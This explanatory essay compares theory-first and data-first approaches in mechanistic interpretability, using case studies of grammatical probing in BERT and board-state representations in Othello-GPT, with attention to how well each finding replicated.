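# Theory-first and data-first discovery in mechanistic interpretability

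## Two ways of finding mechanisms in neural networks

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it responds. A person can inspect every weight and still not know how the network completes a sentence. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines the field by its search for causal mechanisms, the parts and activities inside a network that produce its behaviour.

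Some researchers start with a hypothesis, often from linguistics, psychology or neuroscience, and test whether it holds in the network. For example, if people sort words into nouns and verbs, a language model might too. Others first extract whatever structure they can find, then try to work out what it represents. Without knowing what the methods measure, it is hard to judge whether the starting point affects how well a finding holds up.

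### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its layers then update these vectors in sequence. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations, which change with every input, unlike its weights.

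Each token position has a vector called the residual stream. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream equals the token's initial vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. In large models it can have tens of thousands of dimensions, according to Elhage and colleagues, and information that one layer adds persists until a later layer removes it. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) took the residual stream at layer 20 for the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and converted it into the vocabulary items it most resembled. "France" ranked first and "Paris" third.

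Attention heads move information between positions. In the unfinished sentence "After John and Mary arrived at the shop, John handed a drink to", the model predicts the next word at the final "to", about ten tokens after "Mary". An attention head can copy information about "Mary" into the residual stream at "to". In models that generate text, attention at each position can draw only on that position and earlier ones. Layers also contain multilayer perceptrons, which transform the vector at each position separately.

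The term "feature" regularly causes confusion because researchers use it both for something inside the network and for a property of the input, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams and colleagues recommend philosophy's distinction between the vehicle (the internal structure) and the content (what it represents). It is safer to use "feature" for the vehicle, meaning a direction or other structure in the activations that researchers take to stand for one property of the input.

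### The basic tools

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a labelled property from activations. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe, which should output determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun for "The cat meows for dinner". A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in a recoverable form, but not that the network uses it. A probe with enough capacity can also learn the labelling task by itself, in which case a high score reflects the probe more than the network. Many researchers therefore keep to linear probes, which can detect a property only if the network encodes it linearly.

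Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the experimenter first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields "Paris", and on "The Colosseum is in", which yields "Rome". The experimenter then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was sufficient to carry the difference between the prompts. The technique is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, among other names (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

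If patching one location leaves the answer unchanged, that location may still matter in combination with another. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much patching one location at a time must miss in an idealised case, where the output is a cubic polynomial in the locations and the connection between locations is affine (straight-line). With two locations, single-location patching cannot detect 30 per cent of the dimensions of this class of hypotheses, and with five it cannot detect 71.4 per cent. These percentages are the shares of the polynomial's terms that multiply different variables together: 3 of 10 terms for two variables, and 40 of 56 for five.

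Causal abstraction extends patching from single locations to whole algorithms. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, assigns each of its variables to a place in the network, and checks whether swapping values has the same effect in both. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the researcher's hypothesis is that the network sums the first two numbers and then adds the third. On the inputs 1, 2, 3, the algorithm's intermediate sum is 3 and its answer is 6. On 4, 5, 6, the intermediate sum is 9. Replacing the first intermediate sum with 9 changes the first answer to 12. The researcher then makes the same swap in the network by moving the activation that supposedly holds the intermediate sum from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the network should also output 12.

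Here the swap is called an interchange intervention. The proportion of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy, which *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses to measure how faithful an explanation is. A network can make no errors on its task and still disagree with the proposed algorithm on some swaps, as an example in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) shows. Because a variable may be spread across many neurons, *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also defines a version of the intervention that translates the activations into new coordinates, makes the swap there, and translates them back.

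Steering adds a direction to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) extracted directions for honesty and other concepts and used them to control models. Increasing honesty raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points. An effect like this shows that later layers respond to the change, but not that the model relies on the same direction without steering.

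The sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels at all. Its motivation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more properties than they have neurons by giving each property its own direction, almost at right angles to the others. That would explain why single neurons often respond to unrelated things. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, and so on, and rewrites an activation vector x as

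x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector and nearly all the coefficients f are zero for any one input. Training favours accurate reconstruction with few active entries, and supplies no information about what an entry means. A researcher then reads the passages on which an entry is active. If they all concern the Golden Gate Bridge, the entry gets that name.

### Theory-first and data-first

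In theory-first research, the researcher decides what a result will mean before extracting structure from the network, while in data-first research this happens afterwards. The part-of-speech probe was theory-first because linguists had supplied the categories, and the experiment could only test whether they were recoverable. The SAE was data-first because researchers interpreted its features after extracting them. Davies and Khakzar make much the same distinction between concepts that researchers provide in advance, as in probing, and concepts that they discover in the activations, as in dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs.

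Much work falls between the two. Zou and colleagues start with a named concept and prompt the model to consider how much of it is in each text, but they often use texts without labels, which is closer to data-first work. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, are nearer the theory-first end. They took from psychology the idea that the two main ingredients of jealousy over someone else's success are the other person's superiority and the importance of the domain to one's self-image. They wrote prompts to generate 200 contrasting pairs of scenarios for each ingredient, and looked for matching directions in eight models. They also included the day of the week as a placebo, since it should have no bearing on jealousy.

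*UniCog* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026) is harder to classify because its extraction is largely data-first but its vocabulary is borrowed from the study of human cognition. It trains a system that compresses a model's reasoning into sparse dimensions, much as an SAE would. It justifies the sparsity by analogy with the specialised regions of the human brain, and interprets the dimensions using variants of mathematics problems, treating each variant as calling on a distinct cognitive ability.

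SAEs assume that features are linear, so that their directions add up, and sparse, so that only a few are active at once. An SAE returns a list of such directions even where the network encodes something in another way, and separate training runs can return different lists. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that researchers always choose which components to analyse, at what level of abstraction and under which conditions. They add that researchers can examine and test assumptions that are made explicit, and that unexamined assumptions easily mislead. That seems right, so data-first methods should not be treated as free of assumptions.

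### Where the contrast comes from

Researchers usually call the two approaches top-down and bottom-up. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) argues for the bottom-up approach of studying small pieces "without an a priori theory", because a researcher who starts from a plausible assumption will easily find illusory support for it. Olah's example is an image classifier with a dog-head detector, preceded by detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A linear probe on the earlier layer can combine these features and appear to reveal a dog-head detector where the network has not yet built one. Olah recommends working instead on circuits, small groups of connected features, where claims can become matters of mathematical reasoning. He concedes that such claims are far narrower than the questions people care about.

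Researchers can also go wrong when they look for structure in the data first and interpret it afterward. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, describe a 2021 study of BERT, an early transformer language model. The researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron and saw a compelling pattern. On a different dataset, the same neuron responded most to other kinds of sentences.

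Zou and colleagues argued for top-down work, with representations as the unit of analysis. They wrote that finding circuits takes a great deal of manual effort and that some networks keep working after entire layers are removed, which fits badly with a purely circuit-based account. They borrowed two terms from neuroscience. The "Sherringtonian" view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains cognition through connections between individual neurons. The "Hopfieldian" view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains it through the representational spaces of populations of neurons. Zou and colleagues associated mechanistic interpretability with the first view and their own programme with the second. Neuroscientists had not settled the dispute between these views. That same year, a session at the CCN conference, *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian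 views on neural computations* (2023), aimed to bring the two views together.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argued more strongly for the top-down approach. They point out that meteorologists study the weather without tracing every molecule, and they think a decade of bottom-up work has yielded almost nothing. Their evidence includes Google DeepMind's decision to deprioritise SAEs, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. That result is evidence against using SAEs as detectors, but it has less bearing on whether the features they find are real. Hendrycks also co-authored *Representation Engineering*, so he, like Olah, was recommending his own line of research.

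Davies and Khakzar draw on psychology instead. Behaviourists held that stimulus and response were enough to explain behaviour. The "cognitive revolution" displaced them in the 1960s because their accounts failed to explain language acquisition, problem-solving and working memory. Davies and Khakzar see a counterpart to behaviourism in methods that explain an output by pointing to influential parts of the input. They propose that interpretability now study internal processes, as psychology came to do, by asking which representations a network has learned (semantic interpretation) and which operations it performs on them (algorithmic interpretation). The parallel is a fair reason to ask psychology's questions about a network, though it gives no reason to expect the same answers.

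Researchers also use "top-down" and "bottom-up" differently. For Zou and colleagues, the difference is mainly the size of the unit studied, with populations on one side and neurons and circuits on the other. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines the terms by order of work. Top-down researchers propose candidate algorithms and then try to align them with the network, while bottom-up researchers isolate a circuit and then interpret it. Liu and colleagues call their sparse dimensions top-down. The size of the unit doesn't determine the order of work, since a researcher can test a firm hypothesis on one neuron or search a whole population without a hypothesis. "Theory-first" and "data-first" refer only to whether the hypothesis comes before or after the search.

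Vilas and colleagues advise combining the two approaches because they think neuroscientists have already seen the problems with relying on only one. Exhaustive maps of the brain's wiring did not explain cognition. Speech researchers had long known where the relevant circuits were, but understood them better only after someone hypothesised the computational steps. Sun and Toneva cite a recent result that neither approach identifies a unique explanation, since one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

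Where an idea came from doesn't establish that it is true, so much depends on how it is tested later. The main risk is confirmation-driven overreach, which means making a claim stronger than its evidence because the analysis could detect the expected result but was poorly suited to detecting a rival one. Vilas and colleagues recommend "severe" tests, which would probably expose a claim if it were false. One such test is to run the same analysis on a null model, a network known to lack the mechanism.

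### Four grades of replication

"It replicated" can mean at least four things in this field, and they differ a good deal in what they establish.

1. Same model. Someone runs the analysis again on the same network and gets the same result. This guards against coding errors and lucky samples.
2. Other models or seeds. The result appears in networks of another size or family, or in networks that started training from different random weights (seeds). Olah calls patterns that recur across networks universal. Sentences of the "John and Mary" kind show how partial this can be. In the earlier work that Sun and Toneva review, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium complete them with the same circuit, while the Pythia models share a different one.
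3. Other methods and controls. The result survives a different technique, a placebo such as Shou and Guan's weekdays, or a comparison with an untrained network.
4. Causal role. Someone intervenes on the structure, and the output changes as the claim predicts. Vilas and colleagues cite research on factual recall in which locating the layers that carry a fact did not mean that editing those layers would change the fact effectively.

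A finding need not pass these in order. A circuit can have a well-tested causal role in one model and be absent from another, and a pattern can appear in every model tested without having a causal role in any of them.

The eight cases cover grammar in BERT, board positions in a game-playing network, false beliefs, emotions, numbers, the days of the week, induction heads (attention heads that continue repeated sequences) and the features of sparse autoencoders. The selection includes only findings that other researchers re-examined, so the share of the eight that held up is not a replication rate for either approach or for the field. Researchers may be more likely to re-examine strong results or doubtful ones, and the selection does not show which.

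## Grammar in BERT: probing for linguists' categories

BERT learned English by predicting hidden words in a 3.3-billion-word corpus from the words on either side, without being given grammatical labels or syntax trees. By 2019 it was outperforming earlier systems on many language tasks, including systems with grammar built in. Those grammar-based systems were pipelines in which one program labelled each word's part of speech, the next worked out the syntax, and later ones identified who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same thing. Each stage had definitions and hand-labelled data from linguistics, so researchers could look for the same stages inside BERT.

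### The pipeline claim

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) trained probes for eight labelling tasks. They froze BERT's weights so the network could not adapt to the tasks, and gave each probe only the vectors of the words it had to label. Any information the probe used about the rest of the sentence had to come from those vectors.

They located each task in the network with two measures. For the first, they trained a probe on a weighted average of all layers and recorded which layers received the most weight. For the second, they trained a series of probes, starting with the initial word vectors and adding one layer at a time, and recorded how much each new layer improved the score. If adding layer 5 raised the score from 80 to 85, for example, that layer's gain was five points. They then averaged the layer numbers, weighted by these gains, to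 get the task's "expected layer".

Both measures put the tasks in broadly the same order in the 24-layer BERT-large: parts of speech, phrases, dependencies (links between a word and the word it belongs to), semantic roles (who did what to whom), and coreference. The 12-layer version showed the same general order. The measures differed on depth, however, with most of the improvement in layers 1 to 7 and the weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early gains to easy cases that a probe can predict from shallow cues.

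The order is also an average over many sentences, and individual sentences can depart from it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on BERT's lower layers labelled "toronto" as a place. The label changed to an organisation, the sports team, only after the probes had identified Toronto as the thing that got smoked. A strict pipeline would have settled the entity label before assigning semantic roles.

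Tenney and colleagues called their work exploratory and warned that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it. Their title, "BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline," is much bolder than those caveats.

### Syntax trees as distances

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested for whole syntax trees instead of separate labels. In a dependency tree, the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis was that a single matrix B, the same for every sentence, turns these tree distances into geometric ones:

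d(i, j)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors for words i and j at one layer. The formula subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies the difference by B, and adds up the squares of the resulting numbers. Hewitt and Manning trained B on newspaper sentences with annotated trees to make d² as close as possible to the tree distance between each pair of words.

A companion blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, works with the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The words "store" and "was" stand side by side, but it was the chef who was out of food. In the tree, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away, by way of "to", "went" and "chef". Suppose that B moved these five words to the following positions (the numbers are invented):

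- was: (0, 0, 0, 0)
- chef: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- went: (1, 1, 0, 0)
- to: (1, 1, 1, 0)
- store: (1, 1, 1, 1)

"Store" and "was" differ by 1 in all four coordinates, so d² = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. "Chef" and "was" differ by 1 in only one coordinate, so d² = 1. Joining every pair at distance 1 gives the chain was–chef–went–to–store, which matches that part of the tree. Real vectors fit the tree only approximately, so Hewitt and Manning connected the words using the set of links with the smallest total distance.

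At layer 15 of BERT-large, this placed 82.5 per cent of the links correctly, compared with 48.9 per cent for linking each word to its neighbour. Hewitt and Manning also ran the probe on a null model, which passed the context-free word vectors of ELMo, an earlier language model, through a layer with random weights. The probe reached 59.8 per cent there and 77.0 per cent on ELMo's own trained layer, the closest comparison, so training accounts for about 17 points in ELMo. The trees also fit in a small subspace, since giving B more than 64 or 128 dimensions, out of 1,024, brought no further gain.

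The recovered trees differed from a parser's, though. In the blog post's examples with extra nouns between subject and verb, the subject and verb stayed close together, as they should, but the trees also attached "the" to a verb.

### How much of the grammar is in the probe?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can learn a labelling task by itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label, which it kept in every sentence. No network could have learned these labels beforehand, so a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

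With ELMo, a small multilayer perceptron scored 97.3 per cent on real parts of speech and 92.8 per cent on the random labels, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. A linear probe did almost as well on the real labels (97.2) but much worse on the random ones (71.2), for a selectivity of 26.0. For dependency links, the perceptron scored slightly higher on the random task than on the real one, 93.0 against 92.3.

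Control tasks can also change which layer looks best, and the pipeline claim depends on comparing layers. Probes read parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but their selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 points) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. The same could be true of BERT. Most words have a usual part of speech, and Tenney and colleagues found that a probe got 89 per cent of part-of-speech labels right from BERT's initial word vectors alone. Their expected-layer measure reduces the problem by leaving out cases solved at that point, but their weighted average includes those cases.

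### Information that a task does not need

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed the networks for tense on ordinary sentences.

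A probe on one of these networks reached 82.79 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A probe on the same architecture, trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, reached 82.93 per cent. Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When the networks started with random vectors instead, both figures fell to about 63 per cent, which is still above chance.

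An artificial task gave a similar result. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c into half the strings at random. A probe could still detect the c with accuracy well above chance.

None of these networks was BERT, and predicting a missing word probably requires some grammar. But if a network can encode tense without needing it, we cannot tell from a probe's accuracy whether BERT uses the information it encodes.

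### Removing a property

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) summarises a 2020 argument by Pimentel and colleagues that the more accurate probe is always the better one, however complex. Since a layer cannot contain more information about a sentence than the sentence itself does, Pimentel and colleagues proposed studying how easily a probe can extract that information. Elazar and colleagues instead tested whether BERT uses it. If BERT relies on parts of speech to predict words, removing that information should make its predictions worse.

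Amnesic probing removes a property from a model's representations by training a linear classifier to predict the property, then deleting the directions the classifier relies on. It repeats this with a new classifier on what is left until no classifier beats guessing the most common label. The control deletes the same number of random directions.

In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and BERT predicted it correctly 94 per cent of the time. Deleting coarse part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) lowered accuracy to 61.9 per cent, while random deletions lowered it to 89.7 per cent. A probe could identify where phrases started with 85 per cent accuracy, but deleting that information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT might have used it in earlier layers.

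When the target word was hidden, as in BERT's training, accuracy dropped mainly for function words. It fell from 82 to 17 per cent on determiners such as "the", but only from 43 to 34 per cent on nouns. This makes sense because English has few determiners and many nouns.

To remove dependency labels (such as "subject"), the method deleted 738 directions from 768-dimensional vectors, which left little information of any kind. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) and added two more precise methods. Mean projection deletes one direction per label, based on the difference between the average vector for that label and the average for the others. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the labels. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after removing the property, followed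 by accuracy after deleting the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | Original method, 2020 | Original method, repeated | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 7.05 / 12.31 | 8.74 / 4.67 | 79.49 / 93.98 | 86.82 / 93.71 |
| Fine parts of speech | 12.31 / 56.47 | 14.6 / 4.86 | 65.39 / 93.85 | 70.96 / 94.01 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 61.92 / 89.65 | 72.95 / 90.21 | 86.87 / 94.05 | 90.18 / 93.95 |

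When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the original method, random deletions reduced accuracy more than targeted ones for two of the three properties, so those results alone could not show that BERT used either property. With the newer methods, random deletions had almost no effect, while targeted ones still reduced accuracy by between 4 and 29 points. The causal effect was therefore still present under a better test, but it was much smaller than the 2020 figures suggested. For dependency labels, the loss fell from 87 points to between 7 and 15.

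These deletions took place in BERT's final vectors. They show that its last step, choosing a word, depends on directions associated with grammatical labels, but not whether earlier layers build a syntax tree and work from it.

### The layer order after 2019

Elazar and colleagues also deleted properties from one layer at a time. When the target word was visible, deleting parts of speech reduced performance most at layer 11 of 12, by 41 points, although the pipeline claim had placed parts of speech in early layers. When the word was hidden, the layers around layer 3 and layer 12 mattered most, even though probes could extract parts of speech accurately only towards the end of the network. Named entities fitted the pipeline better, at least when the word was visible. These results came from the original deletion method, so the exact sizes should be treated with caution, but they give little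 reason to think that a property matters most in the layer where a probe extracts it most accurately.

Other re-tests gave the ordering more support. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar order in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, though the information was spread over several layers. In *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, Aoyama and Schneider (2022) examined BERT's word predictions layer by layer instead of using probes, and reported that the localisation found by probing studies replicated.

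*Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) found that models trained on text with shuffled words still did well on language tasks and on probes. The researchers questioned whether masked language models learn a classical pipeline, though they allowed that the tests might be too easy. Either way, a high probe score is weak evidence that a model has learned syntax if a model trained without normal word order can get one too.

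The basic finding that grammatical information is readable has held up best. According to *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022), earlier researchers had recovered tree distances in many languages from multilingual BERT with a single structural probe. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, extended the work on word forms to 25 models, including recent ones such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Linear probes could read inflection, such as tense and number, with 90 to 100 per cent accuracy at nearly every layer. A word's dictionary form was easiest to read in the early layers and harder in later ones.

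These experiments did not show that BERT parses sentences. Parsing would mean building a tree and then using it, and none of the experiments changed a tree inside the network to see whether the output changed to match. The pipeline's order is a reasonable description of where probes succeed on average, but the claim that BERT processes a sentence in that order went beyond the evidence.

### How researchers test linguistic hypotheses now

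Control tasks are now used well beyond grammar. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes beat their controls.

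*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes it as unclear whether structural probes detect abstract syntax or other statistical cues, and tests two such probes under a range of linguistic conditions.

Causal abstraction is a stricter test, but its result depends on how the researcher chooses to map the algorithm's variables to the network's activations. In *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, Salhan and Voudouris objected that these maps are almost unconstrained. Their objection resembles the worry about flexible probes, since a sufficiently flexible map could supply structure that the network lacks.

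Their remedy is to let linguistic theory decide which maps are admissible. In one of their examples, a Turkish sound rule turns n into ŋ (the "ng" in "sing") before g, so sen+ge becomes "seŋge". If a model has an internal feature for this rule, switching that feature off should produce "senge", and switching it on where the rule does not normally apply should turn "sende" into "seŋde". If nothing changes, the model does not use that feature to apply the rule.

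Salhan and Voudouris proposed this without experimental results. Their proposal would make linguistic hypotheses easier to refute, because researchers could no longer rescue a failed hypothesis by searching for a more convenient map. It could also rule out mechanisms that linguists have never described. A fair test would use the same interventions to evaluate at least one non-linguistic explanation, preferably one that predicts a different output.

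## Board states in Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran the causal test that was missing for BERT's syntax trees, but on a smaller network and its representation of a game board.

Li and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts Othello moves tracks the board or relies on what they call "surface statistics", a long list of correlations between moves. Tracking the board would resemble using what psychologists call a mental model, an inner picture of a situation that a person uses to predict what will happen next. For example, someone who hears the moves of a game read aloud can keep the board in mind and work out which moves are legal. Li and colleagues decided to look for the state of all 64 squares before they examined the network's activations, so this part of the work was theory-first.

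### Training on move lists

In Othello, two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and every trapped disc changes colour. A move can recolour discs several squares away, so a list of moves does not directly give the colour of any disc.

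Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer with one token for each of the 60 playable squares. It receives the moves so far and predicts the next one. Its training data contained no boards, no rules and no information about which squares are neighbours. Li and colleagues trained a "synthetic" network on 20 million games of random legal moves and a "championship" network on about 112,000 tournament games. The top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time for the synthetic network, 5.17 per cent for the championship network and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

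Memorised games could not explain this. Li and colleagues also trained a network on data that excluded every game beginning with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the network's error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02 per cent.

### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues then trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer, in per cent.

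| Probe | Untrained network | Championship network | Synthetic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| Nonlinear | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a nonlinear probe may compute the board state itself rather than read it from the network. The same concern motivates Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. The probe probably did not compute the board without help from the network's training, because the same kind of probe got a quarter of the squares wrong on an untrained network. But it could have computed the board from simpler information that the trained network supplied.

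Li and colleagues tested whether the network used its representation of the board by editing that representation. They adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe's output for one square changed to a different state. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because activations from before the edit would otherwise have restored the old board. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N most probable moves and counted the moves that appeared in only one of the two sets.

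With the edit, the average was 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without it. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it. The second result is more impressive because those boards could not have appeared in training.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

Because linear probes performed poorly, Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that it was linear. They used the same synthetic network but labelled discs "mine" or "theirs", depending on whose turn it was, instead of "black" or "white". This raised the accuracy of linear probes from 75.0 per cent to 99.6 per cent. The two papers report very different baseline accuracies for linear probes on untrained networks,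 about 73 per cent in the first and at most 37 per cent in the second, but the new result is far above both.

Three moves show why the labels matter. Black opens with C5, which turns D5 black. White replies with C4, which turns D4 white, and black plays C3, which turns D4 black again. In the table, "mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move.

| Square | After C5 (white to move) | After C4 (black to move) | After C3 (white to move) |
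|---|---|---|---|
| D4 | black, theirs | white, theirs | black, theirs |
| D5 | black, theirs | black, mine | black, theirs |
| E4 | white, mine | white, theirs | white, mine |

D4 changes colour twice but is "theirs" throughout. D5 stays black but goes from "theirs" to "mine" and back.

Suppose the network stores a number m for each occupied square, +1 for mine and −1 for theirs, and a number t for the turn, +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A linear probe for "mine" only has to check whether m is positive. A linear probe for "black" needs weights a, b and c that make am + bt + c positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The table already contains all four combinations:

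- D4 after C5 is black, with m = −1 and t = −1, so −a − b + c > 0.
- D5 after C4 is black, with m = +1 and t = +1, so a + b + c > 0.
- D4 after C4 is white, with m = −1 and t = +1, so −a + b + c < 0.
- E4 after C5 is white, with m = +1 and t = −1, so a − b + c < 0.

Adding the two conditions for black discs gives 2c > 0, and adding the two for white discs gives 2c < 0, so no weights can satisfy all four conditions. Real probes have separate weights for each square, but the argument still applies because a single square goes through all four combinations over many games. A disc is black when m and t have the same sign, which a probe with a hidden layer can learn to check. Neither coding is inherently linear, since a linear probe for "mine" would have failed for the same reason if the network had stored absolute colours.

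The relative coding suits the task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once their colours are swapped. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, switching players each turn. Their edits were much simpler than the earlier ones, since they only added a direction to the residual stream. Adding the "mine" or "theirs" direction flipped a disc with 0.10 errors per case, and adding the "empty" direction erased one with 0.02, compared with about 2.7 without an edit.

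### Where the correction came from

Nanda's research diary, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023), records how he found the linear representation. He expected on theoretical grounds that networks store features as directions, so he suspected that the nonlinear probe was combining simpler, linear features. Chris Olah had predicted the same thing, while Wattenberg had expected a truly nonlinear code. Nanda's expectation didn't specify which features to look for.

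Nanda began by inspecting the model's activations. He took the first 30 moves of a game, changed the last one so that one square went from legal to illegal, and patched activations between the two versions. Patching a single neuron in layer 5 recovered 75 per cent of the difference. In some of the positions that activated this neuron most, one nearby square was black and another white, while in others the colours were reversed. The positions matched once he swapped the colours on every other move. He trained linear probes only after this, separately for black's and white's turns, and they worked.

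Theory suggested looking for the board state and gave a reason to doubt the nonlinear result, but researchers found the right variables by looking at a neuron. Someone could instead have worked them out from the symmetry of Othello. Nanda and colleagues call the relative coding "perfectly sensible" in hindsight and describe the original choice of labels as "projecting our preconceptions".

In theory-first work, it is easy to conclude wrongly that a network lacks some information, because a probe can also fail when the network stores that information in other variables. If Li and colleagues had used only linear probes, they could have concluded that the network hardly tracked the board. They avoided that error by using a nonlinear probe and editing the network's activations, but they still misdescribed how the network encoded the board.

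### Replications

The result has held up well in the original network. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, recreated the linear probes and used them to make near-perfect edits. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) measured 99.4 per cent accuracy at layer 5 on 1,000 held-out games, and almost the same accuracy in the two layers above.

Other networks also represent the board linearly. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Zhang, Hazineh and Chiu (2023) found a linear representation of opposing pieces that affected the network's moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that earlier researchers found linear board representations even in transformers with one layer and one attention head, and stronger ones in deeper networks.

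For chess, *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) cites work in which linear probes recovered the piece on each square and edits shifted the predicted moves as expected. Nanda also noticed the relative coding in Haoxing Du's analysis of Go-playing networks. These games all have exact rules and a fully determined board, so the results are weak evidence about whether a language model tracks everyday situations in the same way. Nanda made this point himself, noting that the board code seems to take up 128 of the network's 512 dimensions, which may be too many for a model with many other things to predict.

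### What "world model" may claim

*Emergent World Beliefs* defines a world model roughly as an internal state that changes with the real situation and that the network uses to make its predictions. The edits are good evidence that Othello-GPT predicts moves from an internal board state, but they do not show that it always does so, or that it computes the board using anything like the rules of Othello.

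Nanda and colleagues found signs that the network has a second way to predict legal moves. From about move 30, the predicted moves were often all legal at an earlier layer than the first one at which probes read the whole board correctly. Editing the network's representation of the board still worked late in the game, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988, so the network seems to combine the board with shortcuts. One possible shortcut is that an empty square is more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up.

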